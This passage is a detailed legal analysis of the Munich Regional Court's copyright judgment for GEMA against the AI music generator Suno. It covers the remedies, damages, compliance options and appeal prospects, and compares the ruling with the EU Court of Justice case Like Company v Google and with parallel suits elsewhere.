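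| Pay for a newspaper notice about the ruling | | €10,000 |
| Pay the €5,049.70 and the costs of the proceedings | | 110 per cent of the sum |

If Suno breaches the injunction, a court can fine it up to €250,000 for each breach or order detention of up to six months. The fine would apply only to future breaches, not to the infringements the court has already found. GEMA would have to apply for a fine and show that Suno was at fault, and the money would go to the state.

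GEMA can enforce each order separately before any appeal is decided. To enforce the whole injunction, it would have to provide €600,000 in security. Until it does, Suno can't be forced to comply, which may be why King described the judgment as not yet enforceable.

Enforcing the judgment before the appeal is decided is risky for GEMA. Under German law, a claimant who enforces a judgment that a higher court later overturns must compensate the defendant for the resulting losses, even if they exceed the security the claimant posted. If Suno withdrew from Germany for a year and then won its appeal, GEMA could owe Suno its lost German profits for that year.

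The newspaper notice is a quarter of a page in the business section of the weekend *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Suno objected that the public already knew about the case. The judges replied that the ruling matters to every author whose works developers have used for training. GEMA may publish the notice only in the six weeks after the judgment becomes final, so the €10,000 security for this order seems to serve no purpose.

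The legal fees are for the January 2025 warning letter. The court calculated them from a value in dispute of €600,000, which is not an estimate of the damages. In the OpenAI case, LG München I (2025) had awarded a similar amount, €4,620.70, and ordered the same kind of notice.

### Why do the money orders leave out two songs?

GEMA can sue only over rights that the composers have entrusted to it. It had them sign the supplementary agreements to remove any doubt about whether its general agreements already cover AI uses. The supplementary agreements cover training, fine-tuning and outputs, and they let GEMA pursue past infringements. This mattered because Suno had collected the songs before anyone signed.

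Suno argued that the agreements were unfair and unclear standard terms, and that GEMA's members should have voted on them. Munich Regional Court I replied that German courts review only whether a contract's main obligations are clear and unsurprising, not whether they are fair. The composers had signed the agreements for this lawsuit, so the terms could hardly have surprised them. A vote would have been needed only to change the general agreements.

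Frank Mertens, a co-author of "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", did not sign. Co-authors can license a joint work only together, so Marian Gold and Bernhard Lloyd could not give GEMA exclusive AI rights without him. But the judges held that Gold and Lloyd could authorise GEMA to use their separate right to stop an infringement. Gold and Lloyd confirmed the authorisation in a further agreement completed a week before the hearing.

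Under German law, a single co-author can claim damages, but must ask for them to be paid to all the co-authors together. GEMA left the two songs out of its claims for disclosure and damages.

The judges also allowed the injunction for these songs under American law. They cited a 2025 decision in a suit against the singer Miley Cyrus, where the claimant had acquired only one co-author's rights.

### Do the money orders cover the American training?

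Suno's duties to pay compensation and to disclose cover all four infringements, although the English translation suggests otherwise. In the translation, the court orders compensation for "all damages relating to" the three German infringements "since July 1, 2023". In the German original, the phrase about the German infringements only adds a start date for them.

The court's reasons confirm this reading. LG München I awards damages and disclosure for the American training in separate passages, and GEMA had asked for that information without a time limit. The dates probably differ because Suno had begun collecting recordings earlier in 2023, before it released its first public version in July.

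American law also allows damages without fault, while German law requires at least negligence. The judges found Suno at least negligent because anyone who uses a copyrighted work must check that they have the right to do so.

### Why did the court prohibit the training?

In Germany, an author can normally obtain an injunction once a court has found an infringement and a risk that it will happen again. American judges have more discretion. Under *eBay v. MercExchange*, a Supreme Court decision on patents that American courts also apply to copyright, a claimant must satisfy four conditions:

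1. It has suffered irreparable harm.
2. Other remedies, such as damages, are inadequate.
3. The balance of hardships between the parties justifies an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Munich judges found irreparable harm because Suno's models were still in use and GEMA could not know how many other close versions they had produced. Damages would compensate only for the past. On hardship, the judges pointed out that Suno could avoid the injunction by taking the licence GEMA was willing to grant. On the public interest, they noted that other companies offer music generators.

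GEMA's willingness to license also helps Suno, because American courts often see such willingness as a sign that money would be adequate compensation. The Supreme Court said in *eBay*, however, that it does not automatically rule out an injunction. The Munich judges answered that a licence also sets terms such as duration and territory, so a fee alone cannot replace it.

A bigger problem with the finding of harm is that the harm the judges described comes from the continued use of models Suno has already trained, and the American part of the injunction does not require Suno to switch those off. It prohibits copying the songs to train a model. Suno argued that the training was over, so there was nothing left to prohibit. The judges replied that a defendant who stops voluntarily must show that the conduct will not recur, and that Suno had not done so. The risk that Suno will copy the songs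 again is a better reason for the order, since it keeps developing new models.

The judges also held Suno's "knowing" (in translation) breach of the American ban on bypassing access controls against it, though earlier in the judgment they had left open whether Suno had made an honest mistake about the law.

### How do German courts calculate damages?

The court decided only that Suno is liable. If the two sides cannot agree on an amount, GEMA will have to go back to court. Section 97 of the German Copyright Act offers three methods of calculation:

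- the claimant's actual loss, including lost profit
- the profit the infringer made from the infringement
- a notional licence fee, meaning what reasonable parties would have agreed for the use in advance

GEMA can choose how to calculate damages after it has seen Suno's figures. Actual loss would be hard to prove because nobody knows how many people listened to an AI version instead of "Daddy Cool". Suno's profit is also hard to divide between songs, because customers pay for a subscription, not individual songs. A notional licence fee avoids both problems, and GEMA would not have to show that Suno would have agreed to pay it.

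Under the licence model for generative AI that GEMA presented in September 2024, it asks providers for 30 per cent of their net income, plus a share of what the generated music earns later. A court would not have to accept that rate. It would want to know whether developers actually pay it, because a price list alone is weak evidence of what reasonable parties would agree to.

The following example uses the 30 per cent rate, but most of the other numbers are invented:

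| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription income | One million subscribers pay $10 a month | $120 million a year |
| German share | 5 per cent | $6 million a year |
| Fee for GEMA's whole repertoire | 30 per cent, with no deductions | $1.8 million a year |
| Fee per work | Suno trained on 500,000 GEMA works, and all count equally | $3.60 a year |
| Fee for the four songs | Each counts equally | $14.40 a year |
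| Fee for the four songs as hits | Each counts 1,000 times the average | $14,400 a year |

The subscriber figure comes from GEMA, which told the court that Suno had more than a million paying subscribers. The price is that of Suno's cheapest monthly plan.

On these assumptions, damages for four songs would be small even over several years. GEMA could argue for much more by pricing each hit separately, as the owner of a famous song might when licensing it for an advertisement. The American claim could also bring revenue from outside Germany into the calculation. A fee of 30 per cent on the full $120 million would be $36 million a year, but that would pay for GEMA's whole repertoire, not just the four songs.

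For the American infringement, GEMA could seek its actual loss and Suno's profits. American law also allows statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. The maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000 per work, or $600,000 for four works. But GEMA had not claimed statutory damages, and they are generally available only if the owner registered the work in the United States before the infringement began.

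The disclosure order may therefore be worth more to GEMA than the damages. Munich Regional Court I understood "revenue" to mean all of Suno's revenue, which would be useful to know in licence negotiations. Suno must also report how often and to what extent it used the songs. It could search its records for the lyrics fairly easily, but finding outputs with a similar melody and different words would take much more work. The judges saw no reason to think the effort excessive.

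### How could Suno comply?

Filters are the cheapest option. A filter can reject a song's lyrics or check a finished recording for a familiar melody before the user hears it. If it worked reliably, it would prevent the infringing outputs, and Suno could argue that it was no longer offering the songs to the public. But a filter wouldn't change the model's parameters, and the court counts a song stored in them as a copy even if only someone with full access to the parameters could make it audible. Filters alone would therefore probably not satisfy the order against storage.

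Suno could instead move the model out of Germany. In a brief dated 7 April 2026, it said it no longer kept any parameters on German servers. The court disregarded this statement because it came after the hearing, and added that it would not have been enough anyway, since German law presumes that an infringer may repeat the infringement until it makes a binding promise to stop, backed by a contractual penalty.

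If Suno's statement is correct, the company may already comply with the order against storage, but the order against offering the songs would still apply. The judges mentioned the German servers when they found that the offer infringed copyright in Germany, so Suno could argue that moving the model changes the result. That argument looks weak because a company can communicate a song to people in Germany from a server abroad.

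Retraining would deal with the parameters themselves, but Suno would have to repeat the whole training process without the six songs. Deleting the original recordings would not be enough, because cover versions, live recordings and remixes contain the same compositions. Suno would have to find these among millions of files, many of which may have misleading titles. After retraining, another rightsholder could still sue over a different song.

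Suno could end the German infringements by withdrawing from Germany, which would mean blocking users there and keeping the model off German servers. It would lose its income from that country. The order on training in the United States would still apply, but it would be difficult to enforce there.

### Does the order reach later versions?

The orders on training and storage refer to what happened in versions 3.5 and 4. Suno cannot escape them just by giving a new model a new number, because German courts extend an injunction to conduct that is essentially the same, a rule lawyers call the core theory. The judges took a similar view when they rejected Suno's complaint that GEMA's requests were too vague. They said it would make no sense to require a new lawsuit for every further partial use or alteration of the songs.

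If Suno trained a later model on the same six songs and it produced them in response to similar prompts, the order would probably cover it. GEMA would still have to prove this, because a similar output from version 4 does not show what a later version has stored. A model trained only on licensed music that did not include the songs would fall outside the order. A model trained on recordings that version 4 generated would be a harder case, since it could pick up a melody without processing the original.

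### Would a licence solve the problem?

The injunction applies only to uses without GEMA's consent, so a licence would let Suno keep its models. The orders cover six songs. Complete Music Update reports that GEMA chose so few to keep the evidence manageable, and that Suno now effectively needs a licence for GEMA's entire repertoire. Needing a full licence is a sensible commercial reading, but it goes further than the ruling. The court's reasoning depends on evidence that the model had memorised the six songs, so it would not automatically apply to an obscure song that Suno trained on but never reproduces in an output.

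Suno says the judges misunderstood both its technology and American law. In court, it argued that unpaid licence fees for training are not a loss the law recognises. But in November 2025 it settled with Warner Music Group, one of the three major record companies, and agreed to introduce new models trained on licensed music. A licence for recordings does not cover the compositions. According to Complete Music Update, collecting societies control the relevant rights in compositions across much of continental Europe, while music publishers probably control them for British and American songs. Suno would therefore need agreements with both.

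Authors' organisations want more societies to follow GEMA. Tom Gray, who chairs the Ivors Academy, a body for songwriters and composers in Britain and Ireland, said that waiting for the United States to produce "flawed precedents" was not the right path. GEMA also wants European lawmakers to help stop AI companies from moving to countries that do not respect copyright.

Lawmakers could also replace individual licences with a new copyright exception. LG München I noted that German proposals to allow training on protected works always include payment for authors. Such a system would spare developers from negotiating with every rightsholder, but authors would lose the power to refuse.

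A licence from GEMA might not cover all six songs in the case. GEMA could license the two Alphaville songs for AI only if Mertens consents or its general agreement with him already covers that use.

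## Could the ruling be reversed, and will other courts follow it?

A higher court could reverse the ruling if Suno appealed in time, but Suno does not appear to have announced an appeal by early December 2026. In August the company was still considering one, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). Suno had one month from receiving the full written judgment to file with the Munich Higher Regional Court. The full text was public by 7 September, so the deadline had very probably passed by early October.

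German courts don't routinely announce appeals, so the lack of news about one doesn't prove that the judgment is final. If the judgment were final, GEMA could publish its notice in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and would have good reason to announce that the case was over.

The two sides could also settle, which would end the case before a higher court ruled. GEMA has said it wants Suno to take a licence. A week before the judgment, GEMA launched PLAI, a service offering licensed datasets for training AI, and by 19 August Suno had announced a licensing deal with the German music company BMG, as Simmons & Simmons report.

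### The appeal in OpenAI's case

OpenAI has appealed GEMA's earlier victory over it to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to GEMA. The appeal, which was still pending in August 2026, will test the reasoning that the Munich court reused against Suno, namely that a model's parameters contain a work if simple prompts can retrieve it.

A ruling for OpenAI on that point would badly weaken GEMA's claim that Suno stores the songs. The evidence of memorisation is stronger for the lyrics than for the tunes, so if the appeal judges decided that the lyrics in the model's parameters were not copies, they would be very unlikely to decide otherwise for the music.

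A ruling for GEMA in the OpenAI appeal would only partly help its case against Suno. The appeal judges could accept that a model contains lyrics it reproduces word for word and still want better evidence that a model contains music. The OpenAI case also includes no claim about training in the United States, so it cannot settle whether a German court may rule on that.

### What can the higher courts review?

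In a public statement quoted by the music distributor iMusician, Suno accuses the court of mischaracterising how the company's technology works, how people use it and how American law applies. These complaints indicate what an appeal would attack. The first two are partly about facts, so the first appeal matters most for them.

The Munich Higher Regional Court can correct errors of law and fact. It normally accepts the lower court's findings of fact, but has to re-examine them if there are specific reasons to doubt them. Wrongly refusing to hear an expert can be such a reason, so Suno could ask again for a technical expert.

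New evidence is harder to introduce, because a party usually has to show that it was not careless in leaving it out earlier. This could hurt both sides, since Suno could have tested its own model before the hearing and GEMA could have submitted its other recordings of the six songs.

The appeal judges can also reconsider jurisdiction. German law normally bars appeals on the ground that the wrong court heard the case, but the Bundesgerichtshof does not apply that restriction to international jurisdiction. Suno can therefore argue again that section 131 of the Collecting Societies Act, written with travelling event organisers in mind, gives a Munich court no power over copying in America.

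After that, the losing side can appeal to the Bundesgerichtshof, but only with permission. CEPIC's *AI litigation in Europe* reports that the Hamburg appeal court gave permission in the LAION case because the legal questions mattered beyond that dispute. The questions in GEMA's cases also matter beyond those disputes. If the Munich appeal judges refused permission, the losing side could ask the Bundesgerichtshof itself for it, provided more than €20,000 was at stake.

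The Bundesgerichtshof reviews only questions of law, so it would not reassess whether the chorus of "Rasputin" is close enough. It also does not review whether a lower court interpreted foreign law correctly, although it can check whether the judges investigated that law properly. The Munich Higher Regional Court would therefore probably make the final German decision on American fair use, and it would have to consider any American decisions issued by then. The lack of an expert on American law would be one of Suno's better arguments before either court.

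### The refused reference to the EU Court of Justice

Much of German copyright law implements EU directives, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decides how to interpret them. A national court can pause a case and send the CJEU questions, a step called a reference for a preliminary ruling. The CJEU answers the questions, but the national court decides the dispute. The answer binds that court and, according to the CJEU, other national courts that face a similar problem.

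Suno asked the Munich judges to refer questions of EU law to the EU court. They declined and interpreted the directives themselves, as a court of first instance may. The Bundesgerichtshof, as a court of last resort, would have to refer any question of EU law that its decision depends on, unless the EU court has already answered it or the answer leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

The two main questions in Suno's case are hard to call settled. The first is whether the text and data mining exception covers the training of generative AI at all. Verfassungsblog (2025) described an open debate on this, and the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, seemed ready to refer questions about the exception to the EU's Court of Justice in the LAION case. The second is the status of the trained model, which Verfassungsblog treated as a separate problem. Scholars in Germany still disagree about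 it, and the English High Court, applying a different statute, found that an image generator contained no copies.

The EU court's broad reading of the reproduction right favours GEMA, but its existing decisions concern things like satellite decoders, and none deals with a work that exists only as probabilities spread across a neural network. The Munich court may be right, but the answer isn't obvious.

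The German court's finding that Suno cannot rely on the legal protection for hosts looks safer under EU law. In June 2026, according to CEPIC, the EU court's Grand Chamber ruled that this protection does not cover a provider with algorithmic control over material its users upload. Suno's claim is even weaker because its model generates the music.

A reference would also take time. The EU court received the Hungarian questions described below on 3 April 2025, and its adviser did not deliver an opinion on them until November 2026. A reference also could not help Suno on every issue, because the EU court does not interpret section 131 or American fair use and would leave the German judges to assess the evidence of memorisation.

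### The Hungarian case against Google

*Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) is the first case on generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice. Like Company runs Hungarian web portals that are open to anyone and earn money from advertising. In July 2023 one of them reported that a singer, Kozsó, wanted to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. Rijo reports that the answer included the dimensions of a special pool and critics' objections, neither of which the article had mentioned.

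Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in its articles. A court in Budapest decided on 10 March 2025 to refer the case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). Two of its four questions concern whether a chatbot's answers can reproduce an article or make it available to the public. The other two concern whether training a language model on articles reproduces them and, if it does, whether the mining exception allows it.

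#### Training and the stored songs

Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, partly because training is not an online use of a press publication. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already made a similar objection. It called the mining exception "the billion-euro question" but said the facts of the case had little to do with it.

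The opinion discusses the trained model only in this hypothetical part, which also covers whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. If the judges follow the advice, they will probably not say whether parameters can contain copies. At the hearing, one judge asked Google about the risk that a model memorises text. According to Hong's report for Courthouse News, Google's lawyer accepted that this risk cannot be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but saw no evidence that Gemini's model had reproduced particular articles. GEMA has such evidence, so its cases are much better suited to deciding whether parameters can contain copies.

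If the Court held that training involves no reproduction, Suno would argue that its parameters cannot be copies either. GEMA could reply that the Munich ruling depends on songs that remained in the model. It could make the same reply if the Court held that the exception covers training.

Suno's biggest difficulty would be how it obtained the recordings. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar generally considers training lawful under the exception, unless the developer circumvents technical protection or takes material from obviously illegal sources. That supports the Munich court's second reason for rejecting the exception. A German court would still have to decide whether YouTube's rolling cipher, which blocks downloading but not listening, counts as technical protection.

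Szpunar's view of rights reservations would also help GEMA. He accepts robots.txt files and even terms of service, if current web crawlers can reliably interpret them. But the Munich court never decided whether YouTube's robots.txt and terms reserved the rights in these songs, and GEMA would still have to answer Suno's other objections to them.

#### Outputs

On the chatbot's answers, Szpunar proposed tests that could affect the Suno ruling more directly:

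- An answer can reproduce an article if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the user no longer needs the original.
- The chatbot makes the article available to the public if this happens systematically in answers to questions about it.
- The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

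The first test is stricter than the one the Munich court applied to the songs. Someone who hears Suno's "Rasputin" may well still want to hear Boney M.'s version. But the press publishers' right protects investment in news, whereas copyright protects creative choices, so the Court need not require the same degree of substitution for a song.

The word "systematically" is a more serious problem for GEMA because it submitted only one successful recording per song. Suno could argue that an occasional match does not communicate a song to the public, and GEMA might struggle to introduce its other recordings on appeal. The Munich court avoided part of this problem by rejecting the making-available claim and relying on a broader, unnamed right. That approach would fail if the EU court required systematic recognisability for every form of communication to the public.

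The third test would make Suno's filters relevant, which they hardly were in Munich. Suno says it trained its models to create new songs, so reproducing old ones is arguably not part of its business model. Suno would then have to show that its safeguards worked. That looks difficult for the recordings in this case if, as GEMA says, the filters did not yet exist. Better filters could give Suno a stronger defence for newer versions.

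Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. He thinks Like Company's example probably does not meet the test for infringement, so the publisher could lose even if the Court adopts rules that help GEMA.

### Which findings could stand alone?

The four infringements share much of their evidence, but a higher court could uphold some and reject others. Most importantly, it could accept as fact that the melodies came from Suno's model but reject the legal conclusion that the parameters are therefore copies.

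| Infringement | Does it depend on the melodies coming from the model? | Does it depend on the parameters being copies in law? | Other weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying for training in the United States | Only for the rejection of fair use | No | Jurisdiction, fair use |
| Storage in Germany | Yes | Yes | The mining exception |
| Offering the model in Germany | Yes | Probably | How reliably users can get the songs |
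| Outputs | Yes, because this makes Suno responsible | No | Suno's responsibility, the size of the public |

The finding that the outputs reproduce the songs is the least likely to be reversed. A higher court could decide that a song in the parameters is only a set of probabilities, and that the first infringing copy is made when the generator produces a recording. Suno would still have made that copy. The success rate of the prompts would not affect this finding, but it could still lead a court to overturn the separate finding that the outputs reached a public.

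If only the output finding survived, GEMA would win much less in practice. Suno could keep the model on German servers as long as its filters blocked infringing songs. GEMA could claim damages for the recordings but not for storage or training. The argument about the mining exception would no longer matter in Germany, because it concerned only the stored copies.

The ruling on offering the model is more vulnerable to reversal. The court reasoned that Suno holds the songs ready for users to retrieve. If the parameters contain no copies, it is hard to say what Suno was holding ready before anyone entered a prompt.

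The ruling on the American claim is probably the most vulnerable of the four. Suno can challenge jurisdiction, and if it succeeds, the court would have to dismiss the claim without deciding whether the training was lawful. If that challenge fails, Suno can still contest fair use, where the Munich judges inferred the purpose of the training largely from six recordings. Neither challenge would affect the German findings.

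A reversal on the facts would hurt GEMA the most. If an expert showed that the lyrics had produced the melodies, GEMA would lose its case on storage and most of its argument that Suno is responsible for the outputs. Such a finding seems unlikely for "Forever Young". A higher court could more easily reverse the ruling on "Rasputin", which is a looser match, and leave the rest in place.

### Will courts in other countries follow it?

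The judgment binds only GEMA and Suno, but other EU courts apply the same directives. They could adopt the reasoning on outputs fairly easily, since it relies on little evidence beyond the songs, the prompts and the recordings. The ruling on training in the United States would be harder to follow, because the Munich court's power to hear that claim came from a German statute and a court elsewhere would need its own basis for jurisdiction.

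English courts do not have to follow the EU court's new decisions. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal against Stability AI on 10 November 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons. The Italian broadcaster RTI and the film company Medusa have sued the AI search company Perplexity in Rome over training on their films and programmes.

The closest parallel is in Denmark, where Koda, GEMA's Danish counterpart, sued Suno in November 2025 over the use of its members' music. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it has to consider the mining exception, it might reject it on the ground that the rights were validly reserved, a question the Munich court left open. CEPIC reports that in October 2025 another Danish court accepted a reservation written in ordinary language in a website's privacy policy. The Hamburg appeal court was stricter about such reservations in the LAION case.
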